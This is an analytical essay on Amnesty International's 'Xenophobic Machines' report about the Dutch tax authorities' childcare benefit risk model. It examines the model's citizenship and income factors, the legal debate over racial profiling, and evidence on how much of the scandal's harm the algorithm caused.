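# Amnesty International's "Xenophobic Machines" report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

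## The scandal, the risk model and how the report was made

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is a human rights analysis of the risk classification model, a computer system that the Dutch tax authorities used to select childcare benefit applications for checking. It followed the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), in which the authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits. Amnesty, an international human rights organisation, argued that the model had discriminated against applicants without Dutch citizenship, and that the government had done too little to prevent this or stop it happening again. The report is dated only October 2021. Amnesty presented it in New York on 26 October, at a side event during the United Nations General Assembly, according to its list of frequently asked questions about the report,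 *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*.

### The benefit and the scandal

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefits scheme in 2005. The state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3% for high-income households up to 96% for low-income ones. The Benefits division (Toeslagen) of the tax authorities pays the money in advance, often before checking the details. It works out the final amount later and reclaims any surplus.

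The people least able to repay therefore owe the largest debts. On a yearly childcare bill of €20,000, a family at the top benefit rate receives €19,200 and a high-income family receives €6,660. If the Benefits division later decides that neither was entitled to any of it, the poorer family owes almost three times as much.

From 2011 the government pursued benefit fraud harder and with more automation, and it left officials little room to consider a family's circumstances. A criminal gang added to the pressure by bringing people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registering them at Dutch addresses, claiming benefits in their names and sending them home with a little cash. The tax authorities then treated parents who had only made a mistake as severely as fraudsters. Drawing on earlier official inquiries, Amnesty International recounts that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a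 late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution, was enough for the authorities to take back everything a family had received and stop all future payments. Parents who asked what they had got wrong often received no answer.

Repayment was even harder for parents given the extra label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", because they could not pay in instalments. The tax authorities applied this label by default, without investigating the case, to anyone they had marked as a fraudster who either had more than €3,000 to repay or had received more than €10,000 in a year. They used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly, not because it was evidence of intent. Debt, evictions, illness and divorces followed.

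The affair came to wide public attention in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had wronged these parents, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned. People still disagree about how many victims there were and which cause did the most harm, but the roles of the model, the officials and the law are clearer. The model determined whose applications officials would review. Officials then decided whom to call a fraudster, and the law, as the authorities interpreted it, determined what parents owed.

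### From application to risk score

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from a report the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published in July 2020, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Its inspectors visited the Benefits division in April 2019 and January 2020, questioned the director and staff, and examined the computer systems. They also obtained eight of the model's scorecards, the tables of points it used to rate applications.

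The model came into use in 2013. The director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch mistakes while the division was still paying advances, so that parents would not face a large bill after the end of the year.

An application went first into the division's main payment system. The legal conditions were built into this system as rules, as the government explained in a November 2021 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The system calculated a draft award from what the parent had entered, and once a month it turned the pending drafts into formal decisions and scheduled the payments. Just before that monthly step, the risk model compared each new application, and each change to an existing one, with past examples that officials had found correct or incorrect. It rated the risk higher the more closely the application or change resembled the incorrect examples.

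The model used the scorecard to make this comparison. Training on the examples produced a list of risk factors with points for each, and the division expressed the total as a risk score between 0 and 1. The tax authorities said there were several dozen factors and insisted that an application reached a high score only if it scored on several of them.

The regulator recorded two descriptions of what happened next. In one, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores. In the other, from the Benefits division's correspondence, they checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8 and used any remaining capacity to check the highest-scoring applications below that. Low-scoring applications went through automatically.

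Selected applications were no longer processed automatically. An official examined each one by hand and usually asked the parent for documents, but could not see which factors had produced the score. Amnesty describes the immediate effect as a suspension of payments. The state secretary for finance responsible for benefits described it more mildly in answers of November 2020, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). According to those answers, selection always made a new advance arrive somewhat later but, unlike in some investigations of organised fraud, officials did not cut off a benefit before examining the evidence. Both descriptions fit the same pause. Its length would matter more to a family living on the money than what it was called, and "somewhat later" does not specify that length.

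The score estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate. Fraud requires intent, which the model did not assess, and officials applied the fraud label. But the authorities did not clearly separate inaccuracy from fraud. They called the checks "supervision", and Amnesty pointed to their 2016 policy paper, which described supervision as a way to catch errors, abuse and fraud early. Amnesty therefore treated the model as fraud monitoring. The state secretary also wrote of an indication of the likelihood of fraud when explaining to parliament why citizenship had been among the factors.

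### Who changed the model

Amnesty calls the model a self-learning algorithm, meaning one that learns from experience and changes how it works without people programming each change. That description is fair, but the published evidence suggests that the model changed in batches, when staff chose to retrain it, rather than from day to day. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose the factors from past experience, and the model then weighted them, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer in December 2021. Staff retrained the model on individual applications that officials had finished handling. The regulator's eight scorecards date from four points in 2016, one in 2017, two in 2018 and one in 2019. When a factor had lost its relevance, analysts stopped offering it to the model, according to the same letter.

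The training examples are more troubling than the method. An application counted as "incorrect" if an official had judged it so, under rules that could make the outcome depend on a signature. The government at first denied that findings from organised fraud investigations went into the model. In November 2020 the state secretary corrected this, telling the Tweede Kamer that the outcomes of some parents' cases in those investigations had been used for training, and that nobody yet knew how many. By then an official advisory committee had found "institutional bias" in the treatment of parents in part of these investigations. Staff had never removed a case from the training set, so any wrong judgments in it would have distorted what the model learned about risky applications.

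Amnesty also calls the model a black box system, meaning one whose workings are hidden from its users or from others. The secrecy came from the organisation rather than the mathematics, since a scorecard is fairly readable and the regulator read eight of them. The officials who handled the selected cases did not know why the system had picked them, and parents knew even less. As late as November 2020, the state secretary declined to publish the factors, arguing that people would use them to game the system.

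### What the model scored

The government did publish a list of the model's risk factors a year later, in a table titled *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*. It covers 2014 to 2019, and the factors vary from year to year. They include the distance between home and childcare centre, the number of times an applicant had moved house, the number of outstanding debts and the number of people registered at the address. Factors could strengthen or weaken one another. For example, two people at one address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children, who would be unusual applicants for childcare benefits.

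The risk model also used income, as the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed in November 2021. The tax authorities acknowledged that they had used it since at least March 2016 and that low incomes raised the score, according to NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021). They defended this by saying that income correlates with the chance of a wrongful application, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021), which put the number of factors at about 20. In its questions and answers, Amnesty International had attributed the heavy toll on poor families to what happened after selection, namely larger sums to repay, the €3,000 label and a lack of savings. The income factor meant that poverty also made families more likely to be selected.

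The risk model considered whether a person had Dutch citizenship but did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. In the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the nationality field added 8 points, as did a missing or unknown value, and the other subtracted 1. The Data Protection Authority printed an excerpt of the scorecard without a key, but the 8 points presumably went to people without Dutch citizenship, since the director confirmed that lacking it counted as a higher risk.

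The state secretary said the citizenship factor was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and the risk of errors when foreign students applied for rent benefit, which is separate from childcare benefit. The factor did not test whether parents met a legal condition for childcare benefit. Parents without Dutch citizenship have a right to it if they live in the country lawfully, and officials may need to know their nationality to establish that. But the scorecards had a factor for lacking Dutch citizenship and none for lawful residence or for whether an EU citizen had registered with a municipality.

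The tax authorities said they had used the factor since 2013. The regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016, because no documentation of earlier training rounds existed. The factor's weight declined, and in October 2018 it disappeared from the childcare scorecard, after training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The model remained in use until July 2020.

The regulator had concluded that the model used nationality data only for this one question, but in April 2022 the government informed the Tweede Kamer that nationality had also played a part in a factor called "age of citizen service number". Dutch authorities use this number to identify people. Amnesty calls a seemingly neutral feature, such as a postal code, a proxy if it correlates with a protected one, such as ethnicity. The age of the number would be a good example even without any nationality data in it,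 because an adult with a new number has probably just arrived in the country.

The same letter summarised an official study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compared the people whom officials had selected for manual checks with all recipients. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. The government added that changing any one characteristic would probably have left a selected person in the highest-risk group, because the others also raised the score. The study's coverage of the early years is incomplete because the scores for 2014 could not be recovered.

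### Nationality outside the model

The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality. Someone with both a Dutch and a Turkish passport received the same points for citizenship as any other Dutch applicant. People often say, wrongly, that the model penalised applicants for holding a second nationality. The confusion is understandable because the Data Protection Authority also investigated second nationalities in two other settings.

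Until January 2014 the population register recorded the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and the Benefits division's payment system copied them. The payment system kept the old entries after the register stopped recording second nationalities. In July 2017 the tax authorities told the regulator that they held no such data, and in April 2019 the director admitted that this was wrong. In January 2020 the payment system still listed a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

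The other setting was the investigation of organised fraud. In 2013 the tax authorities set up a joint team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue "facilitators", people who deliberately organised false claims. The team often targeted childcare organisations. After a tip, staff retrieved data on all the parents involved, including their first and second nationalities, and from 2014 they put the nationalities in a summary table. They theorised that shared family ties, neighbourhood or nationality might point to an organised scheme. Occasionally they also looked up the parents' risk scores, so the citizenship factor could indirectly influence a fraud investigation. The tax authorities denied using the scores to choose which cases to investigate.

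Twice in early 2014, staff searched for everyone of a given nationality. The better-known case began with income tax returns. Up to 40 people a day were filing from one internet address, which investigators traced to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The returns came from 120 to 150 people in total, and nearly all claimed incorrect deductions for gifts. The suspicion was that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, not that they were committing the fraud themselves. The Benefits division nevertheless searched for every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including dual nationals, and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The resulting memo reported no clear link between abuse and nationality.

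The evidence shows that officials retrieved and analysed the data of all 6,047 applicants after the alert. Amnesty International writes that the alert led to an investigation of all of them, but it is unknown whether officials checked these people individually. The tax authorities maintained that nothing further happened after the analysis, and the regulator could not establish that this was true. The state secretary told parliament that the search should never have taken place.

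The Bulgarian case receives less attention, although its consequences for individuals are on record. Two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation had become active again. In response, staff acted on a theory about Bulgarians, without needing a risk score. They searched a database for all Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding seven months, found 363, rated 246 of them as risky and decided to send those 246 a letter calling them to the tax office counter. According to the state secretary, changes to individual benefits followed.

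The regulator judged the storage, the citizenship factor and the fraud searches all to be unlawful, and the latter two discriminatory as well.

### How Amnesty worked

Amnesty based its research on documents. Its account of how the model worked relied mainly on the Data Protection Authority's report, along with papers that parliament and ministries had released after the scandal and the records of parliamentary debates. Its account of the harm to families drew on *Ongekend onrecht* and press coverage. Amnesty had no access to the model or its data, interviewed no victims and analysed no individual files. It said the files held no information on how or why the system had selected a parent. When asked how many people the model had harmed, Amnesty said it did not know.

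Before publication, Amnesty sent its legal analysis and a description of the model to Mark Rutte, then caretaker prime minister. The government replied on 27 August 2021. Amnesty changed some of its conclusions in response and wrote again, and received further replies on 15 and 27 September.

Made in this way, the report was generally strong on law but added few new facts. Amnesty's main source, the regulator, had investigated only nationality, which helps to explain why the information about income as a risk factor came from journalists. The report also came out too early to use a set of internal documents on the model that the government released a month later, on 26 November 2021. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists these documents, which include a 75-page data protection assessment and the instructions for risk selection that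 staff had worked with in March 2014.

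## Was scoring citizenship racial profiling?

When Amnesty International published its report, the Data Protection Authority had already found the citizenship factor discriminatory, and the minister of finance had accepted that finding. Amnesty argued that the factor discriminated by ethnicity as well as by nationality, and that using it was racial profiling. The distinction matters legally because a state may sometimes treat citizens and foreigners differently, such as in voting rights, but can hardly ever justify treating ethnic groups differently.

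Discrimination is direct when a rule treats people worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by giving foreigners extra risk points. It is indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Extra points for a postal code might do this if mostly minority families lived there. The citizenship factor distinguished directly by nationality. It did not include ethnicity, so any ethnic discrimination would have to be indirect, unless nationality and ethnicity are so closely linked that a rule about one is a rule about the other.

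### Amnesty's argument

Amnesty starts from the fact that foreign parents living lawfully in the Netherlands had the same right to childcare benefit as Dutch parents. They were more likely to face a manual check, however, because the model raised the risk score of applicants without Dutch citizenship. Amnesty accepts that officials may consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to a benefit, because a state can reserve welfare for people with close enough ties to it, but it objects to using nationality to predict who will break the rules.

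The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both describe ethnicity as the idea of social groups that share traits such as nationality, religion, language and culture. Amnesty therefore calls nationality a "constitutive element" of ethnicity, and concludes that scoring people by nationality to find fraudsters amounts to treating them differently by ethnicity.

Amnesty also argued that nothing could justify scoring citizenship. It accepted that investigators may use ethnicity in rare cases, such as when verified evidence in a criminal investigation points to a particular person. A risk score, however, starts with every applicant rather than with suspicion of a particular person. Amnesty did not think it had to prove a hostile motive, because the UN Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination covers distinctions that have either the purpose or the effect of impairing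 people's rights.

Amnesty relied on a December 2020 definition of "racial profiling" by the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the UN convention against such discrimination. The definition covers police and other law enforcers who rely "to any degree" on characteristics such as race, descent or "national or ethnic origin" when they choose whom to investigate or decide whether someone is involved in crime. Amnesty's own definition includes nationality, which is not obviously the same as the committee's "national origin".

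Amnesty also claimed there was intersectional discrimination, which arises from several characteristics together. The repayment rules hit low-income families hardest, and ethnic minorities are overrepresented among people with low incomes. A poor family without Dutch citizenship could therefore be worse off twice, first in the model's selection and then under the officials' repayment rules. The reasoning is sound, but Amnesty had no figures on how many families were affected in this way.

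### The government's replies

Amnesty reports that the government, responding to its draft analysis, argued among other things that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty said this argument had no merit, and it was right. Asking whether someone is Dutch is asking about nationality, even if the model then treats Germans and Ghanaians alike. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the regulator's report, which the minister of finance had endorsed in September 2020 and which describes the use of applicants' nationality for this factor.

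The government also replied that the model had processed no data on race or ethnicity. Amnesty had argued that scoring citizenship discriminated by ethnicity, not that the model used such data. It noted that the government had not disputed this argument, though that is only weak evidence of agreement. The reply is still a poor defence, because a system can use a proxy such as citizenship to disadvantage an ethnic group without storing anyone's ethnicity.

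Another reply was that the Data Protection Authority had not established that officials stopped anyone's benefit because of nationality after the model had selected them. Amnesty called this beside the point, since its complaint was about the selection itself. The Authority had likewise treated a greater chance of a manual check as enough to count as a disadvantage. The reply limits what anyone can claim about the officials, but it does not answer the objection to the model.

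The tax authorities insisted that they were supervising accuracy, not monitoring fraud. If so, the term "racial profiling" may not fit, because the UN definition concerns law enforcement officials. According to the Data Protection Authority, the Benefits division had no powers of criminal investigation and could only pass suspected fraud to the FIOD, the tax authorities' criminal investigation service. An official who asks a parent for a childcare contract is also doing something quite different from a police officer who stops a driver. Amnesty's answer relied on the 2016 policy paper, which linked supervision to catching fraud. Even if that answer fails, the general bans on discrimination still apply, because they bind every public authority.

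The government conceded much of this on the day the report came out. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, and Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister, replied to Amnesty in a letter from the finance ministry's benefits directorate (DG Toeslagen, *Reactie op uw rapport*, 2021) and sent parliament a copy the same day (Van Huffelen and Ollongren, 2021). They wrote that the division's approach to fraud had been neither fair nor unprejudiced, and that parents without Dutch nationality had been more likely to be checked for that reason alone. They apologised again.

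The two ministers discussed these checks under the heading of fraud, which weakened the argument that the model had only monitored accuracy. They offered to discuss where Amnesty's conclusions differed from the regulator's, but they did not concede racial profiling, and the letter never mentions ethnicity.

### "Not the only factor"

In December 2020, responding to an earlier Amnesty report on predictive policing in Roermond, the Ministry of Justice and Security wrote that officials may use nationality in a risk profile as long as it is not the only factor. The director of the Benefits division had similarly told the Data Protection Authority that lacking Dutch citizenship was never enough by itself for a high score in the childcare model. In January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte told parliament that he was willing "in principle" to exclude nationality from risk profiles, unless there was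 an objective justification for using it.

Even if that is true, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants can be treated very differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 of them Dutch and 200 not. All the other factors together give each person 0 to 9 points, spread evenly in both groups. Applicants who are not Dutch get one extra point, and officials check everyone who scores 9 or more.

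| Invented example | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Points needed from other factors | 9 | 8 |
| Applicants checked | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Share of all checks | two thirds | one third |

Nobody in this example is checked for citizenship alone, since everyone selected has at least 8 points from other factors. But the one extra point doubles the rate at which non-Dutch applicants are checked, and they make up a fifth of all applicants and a third of those checked. Twenty of them would not have been checked if they were Dutch, because they have only 8 points from other factors and the 80 Dutch applicants with 8 points are not checked. The real gap could have been smaller or larger. Scores for citizens and others differed by nine points in the May 2018 scorecard, but that figure alone does not show how much citizenship raised the odds of a check.

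A defender of the model could argue that the extra point is fair if it is accurate. If non-Dutch applicants with 8 other points make mistakes as often as Dutch applicants with 9, the higher rate of checks would reflect a real difference in risk. This is a better argument than the ministry's "not the only factor", but it needs evidence. Even if the point is accurate for the group, there is still a legal question of whether the state may hold the group's average against an individual member. The UN committee's phrase "to any degree" directly rules out the ministry's argument, at least for the characteristics in the committee's definition.

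### What the regulator decided

The Data Protection Authority used a four-part test to decide whether the citizenship factor was discriminatory. It found that Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were comparable, that the model distinguished between them, that this put one group at a disadvantage, and that there was no reasonable and objective justification. It put the burden of justification on the Benefits division, which had not met it.

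Foreign parents must be lawfully resident to qualify, a condition that Dutch parents do not have to meet, so as a group they have one more way of being ineligible. This is probably the best case for treating them differently. The regulator replied that the division could have scored lawful residence directly, using one factor that combined Dutch nationality, EU nationality with registration in a municipality, and other nationalities with a valid residence permit. Since this less intrusive option existed, using citizenship alone was unnecessary and therefore unlawful under data protection law. It was also disproportionate to its purpose and therefore discriminatory.

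This answers the eligibility argument but not the argument from accuracy. The model was meant to predict all kinds of mistakes, including wrong hours or wrong income, which a residence check would not predict. The regulator did not ask whether citizenship might have predicted those mistakes well enough to justify its use. It could have answered the accuracy argument with a stricter standard cited in its own report, from European case law that allows different treatment by nationality only for "very weighty reasons". The regulator applied this standard to the searches for Ghanaians and Bulgarians, because each singled out one nationality, but applied a milder one to the risk model.

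On 25 November 2021, a month after Amnesty's report, the regulator fined the minister of finance €2.75 million. Its decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), imposed the fine for three violations: storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, scoring citizenship in the model, and using nationality in investigations of organised fraud. Only part of the €2.75 million was therefore a fine for the algorithm.

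The Data Protection Authority was much more cautious about ethnicity. Data protection law puts special limits on data that reveal race or ethnic origin. The regulator thought nationality was not such data, because it is a legal status and at most hints at someone's origin. It would have decided otherwise if the division had combined nationality with data such as country of birth, had meant to distinguish by ethnicity, or could reasonably have foreseen doing so. It found none of these, so it concluded that racial discrimination had not been sufficiently shown.

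Amnesty objected that this confused the type of data with the type of discrimination. It argued that the regulator should have asked whether scoring nationality led to different treatment by ethnicity, and whether anything justified the difference. The text of the regulator's report supports this criticism. The passage on racial discrimination relies on the earlier passage on types of data and does not separately examine who was affected. An annex goes further and states that the division could not have profiled people by ethnicity, in data protection terms, because it did not have the necessary data, which would rule out ethnic profiling through any proxy.

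The regulator also based its conclusion on the mistaken belief that the model used nationality for only one question. None of this proves that the factor discriminated by ethnicity, but the regulator never properly examined whether it did.

### From nationality to ethnicity

Amnesty's step from nationality to ethnicity is the weakest in its argument. The courts' definitions name common nationality as one of several marks of an ethnic group, but it does not follow that every distinction by nationality is a distinction by ethnicity. "Not Dutch" is also an odd description of an ethnic group, since non-Dutch people have no common nationality, language or religion.

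The nationalities of the non-Dutch applicants make it even harder to equate scoring citizenship with racial profiling. An annex to the Data Protection Authority's report reproduces an overview of 2014 benefit applications by nationality. Among people living in the Netherlands, it lists 1,910 childcare benefit applications from Poles, 1,646 from Germans, 778 from British citizens, 742 from Belgians, 360 from people with Turkish nationality and 226 from people with Moroccan nationality. Parents of Turkish or Moroccan descent who had Dutch passports gained no points from the citizenship factor. The factor therefore added points for many western Europeans but not for many members of the minorities most often discussed in the scandal.

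International case law does not support Amnesty's position here either. The UN convention against racial discrimination does not apply to distinctions that a state makes between citizens and non-citizens. The UN committee that monitors the convention reads this exception narrowly, and since 2004 has held that such distinctions are discriminatory if they lack a legitimate aim or go further than the aim requires. But in February 2021 the International Court of Justice ruled in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* that "national origin" in the convention does not include a person's current nationality. It reasoned that national origin is fixed at birth, whereas nationality can change.

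The EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar view in *Jyske Finans* (2017), a case with facts close to the Dutch ones. A Danish lender had asked a customer for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and found no direct or indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

Amnesty would have had a better case if it had argued indirect discrimination and left the definition of ethnicity alone. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands without Dutch nationality has foreign origins, and most people with Dutch nationality do not. A penalty for lacking citizenship therefore falls almost entirely on people of foreign origin, even if it misses many of them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar argument in *Biao v. Denmark* (2016). It found that a family reunification rule favouring people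 who had been Danish citizens for at least 28 years mainly disadvantaged Danes of foreign origin, and that this was indirect discrimination.

Showing that the risk model indirectly discriminated by ethnicity would require comparing selection rates by origin and measuring how much of any difference came from the citizenship factor. Amnesty had no access to such data. Discrimination by nationality is well established, and indirect discrimination by ethnicity is plausible. The claim of racial profiling depends on reading both "national origin" and "law enforcement" broadly, which human rights bodies are more likely to accept than courts.

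### Did the design show prejudice?

Although Amnesty had said that intent was unnecessary, it also argued that the citizenship factor and the fraud searches by nationality together showed that racial prejudice had motivated the tax authorities. Part of its evidence was a report in the newspaper Trouw that officials had called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The remark is ugly and is evidence about the officials who made it, but it is weak evidence about the model, because people from the Dutch Caribbean normally have Dutch nationality and would have gained no points from the citizenship factor.

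The government gave a less sinister explanation: according to the Data Protection Authority's fining decision, the minister said that the factor was included because of findings from earlier checks. If so, analysts might have kept it because it seemed to predict errors, regardless of their views on foreigners. Its removal in 2018, once it no longer helped to predict errors, fits this explanation.

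Past findings, however, depend on where officials looked. If officials had looked harder at foreign applicants, they would have found more errors among them, and the model would have learned to score foreigners as riskier. The model did learn from some of the fraud investigations, part of which had shown institutional bias. The state secretary justified the factor by citing the Bulgarian fraud and foreign students' errors over rent benefit, which were also a poor basis for judging parents who applied for childcare benefit. The minister admitted to the regulator that such a factor needs an objective basis and that this one had lacked it.

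The record therefore supports the charge that the authorities generalised carelessly, holding the conduct of a few foreigners against all of them. It does not show that the model's designers were racially prejudiced. Nobody has published the discussions in which they chose citizenship as a risk factor, and Amnesty interviewed none of the designers.

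## How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

The citizenship factor made some parents more likely to be checked, but a fair check does little damage. Showing that the risk model discriminated therefore doesn't show how many families it helped to ruin, and Amnesty has given more than one answer to that question.

### Amnesty's report and its press release

In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International calls the risk model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The other causes it names include harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law, ruthless debt recovery and obstructed investigations. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. In its Q&A, it adds that white Dutch parents were also victims and describes risk profiling as one in a series of government errors.

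The press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, makes a stronger claim. Amnesty first describes racial profiling in the design of the system, then writes that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud "as a result". In the same release, Merel Koning, Amnesty's adviser on technology, more cautiously blames a "disgraceful process which included a xenophobic algorithm". Two years later, Amnesty International (2023) wrote that the algorithm had "partly" led to the scandal. Outside Amnesty, Krott also takes the stronger view in *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, placing the discriminatory algorithm at the heart of the affair.

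The best argument that the algorithm caused much of the harm is that parents were selected before they were investigated. If two parents had the same incomplete paperwork, the one with a high risk score could lose everything, while the other might never hear about it. The model also learned from officials' verdicts, so it could then send them more parents of the same kind. But this argument only covers parents whom the model selected, and the Benefits division also selected people in several other ways.

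### The case for blaming the law

The journalist Jesse Frederik is among those who put more weight on all-or-nothing repayment rules, political pressure and the courts that upheld the rules than on the algorithm. As the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) explains, article 26 of the general act on income-dependent benefits originally required the Benefits division to reclaim the whole of any overpayment, with no room to reduce the amount. Until the end of 2019, the division was also strict in deciding what counted as an overpayment, as the state secretary for finance told parliament in April 2022.

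Together these rules could turn a small shortfall into an absurdly large debt. A family at the top benefit rate with a €20,000 childcare bill had to pay €800 of it. If the family paid only €700, it could have to repay its entire €19,200 benefit because it was €100 short.

Going to court did not solve this, because the judicial division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict recovery policy until October 2019. It then ruled that the law left room to consider the consequences for parents. Parliament has since amended article 26.

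None of this depended on how a parent had come to an official's attention. The strict policy was also older than the model, which was introduced in 2013 and so cannot explain earlier debts.

### How many victims the model selected

In January 2024 the Benefits division published *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a count of the people the model had selected. It covers 2014 to 2019 and leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete.

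| Childcare benefit applicants, 2014–2019 | People |
|---|---|
| Selected by the model | 20,022 |
| Benefit stopped after the check | 9,108 |
| Benefit reduced | 5,764 |
| Benefit unchanged | 6,728 |
| Benefit raised | 1,753 |
| Later labelled "deliberate intent or gross negligence" | 2,023 |
| Recognised as victims of the scandal | 4,451 |

Some people appear in more than one row because the model selected them more than once. The last row includes people the compensation office had recognised only provisionally.

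These figures do not support the press release. About 44,000 people eventually received compensation, so the 4,451 are roughly a tenth of them. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the office kept recognising victims after the count. But even if all 20,022 had been victims, they would be fewer than half of those compensated. The count also does not show that the model's selection caused each person's trouble. Someone might have qualified for compensation because of a fraud investigation in one year and been selected by the model in another.

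The model can also account for only a small share of the fraud labels. Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 debtors received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and a later sample suggested that about 94% of these labels were unjustified. The 2,023 parents who received the label after the model had selected them make up at most about a tenth of those debtors.

Still, the model did serious damage to some families. Checks lowered the childcare benefit by an average of €4,488, from an average of €9,971. In almost a fifth of cases the cut was more than €10,000. The division stopped the benefit in 10,181 cases, and in 6,699 of these it had asked the parent for evidence but never sent a reminder. Some parents may therefore have lost their benefit because they did not answer a letter, whether or not they were entitled to it.

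The division then examined whether officials had been harsher with people selected by the model. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), its staff, supervised by two professors, compared 600 childcare applications selected by the model with 600 selected by a simpler rule, which picked out parents with high benefit amounts. The study found no sign that officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them. Among parents who had not fully answered a request for evidence, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model group and 14 of 197 in the other group.

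This comparison is useful evidence about officials, but both processes were strict. The reviewers recorded which steps officials had taken and did not judge whether the decisions were right. They found no nationality data in the sampled files, so officials probably did not rely on recorded nationality at that stage, although a name can suggest where someone comes from.

The same study corrects Amnesty's account of how selection affected payments. Parents with a new application had to wait for the money, while those who had reported a change to an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount until the official finished the review.

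Without the citizenship factor, some of the applicants officials checked would have been different people, because officials could check only a limited number of applications a month. The factor therefore mainly affected who was harmed, and had much less effect on how many people were. A milder repayment rule would have reduced the debts of affected parents, however their cases came to officials' attention.

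The model as a whole is harder to dismiss as a cause of harm. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 63% of the childcare cases it selected, presumably a higher share than a random selection of applicants would have produced. Because the law punished small mistakes severely, a tool that was good at finding mistakes could increase the total harm even without any bias.

### What the differences by origin show

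The best data on origin come from the Institute for Human Rights, which had received several dozen complaints of discrimination by the Benefits division. For its *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), it obtained data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people).

The Institute classified people as of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, with or without a Dutch one, or if it inferred from their citizen service number that they had immigrated after 1 January 1989. It classified everyone else as of Dutch descent. The Institute then compared how often each group went through different kinds of checks, received the intent label or appeared in the FSV, the tax authorities' register of fraud signals.

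| 2014 | Dutch descent | Foreign descent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 |
| High-benefit rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 |
| Group fraud investigations (CAF) | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 |
| Checks at the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 1.69 |
| Intent or gross negligence label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 |
| Listed in the FSV at any time | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 |

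An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. When the event is rare, the ratio is close to how many times as likely the event is in the first group, so the model was about eight times as likely to select parents of foreign descent as other parents. The figures for the intent label are less certain because the Institute had to search for the label in officials' free-text notes.

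The gaps are very large and are real differences in treatment, but much of the table concerns routes that did not use the citizenship factor. The high-benefit rule selected people by the amount they received, but still produced a ratio of 5.60. The biggest gap is in the group fraud investigations. These reached parents through their childcare organisation or childminding agency, as shown in *Aanvullende Analyse CAF zaken* (2020), a paper by Uitvoering Herstel Toeslagen, the office that runs the compensation scheme. A parent could therefore become a suspect because of their choice of childminder, whatever their risk score.

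The model gave Dutch citizens with a second nationality no extra points for lacking citizenship, yet in 2014 it selected 1.43% of them, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch descent. It selected 3.83% of people without Dutch nationality. The citizenship factor may explain part of the difference between dual nationals and non-citizens, but it cannot explain why the model selected dual nationals so much more often than people of Dutch descent.

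Income and household type could help explain the gaps between parents of foreign and Dutch descent. According to a government annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected childcare applicants had a partner, compared with 86% of all applicants. The selected applicants' average social assistance payment was €1,172, compared with €123 for all applicants. If parents of foreign descent were more often single or poor, the model would have selected them more often even without using citizenship as a factor. The Institute found that the gaps by descent remained when it separated parents by sex, number of children and type of childcare, but it had no data on income or partners.

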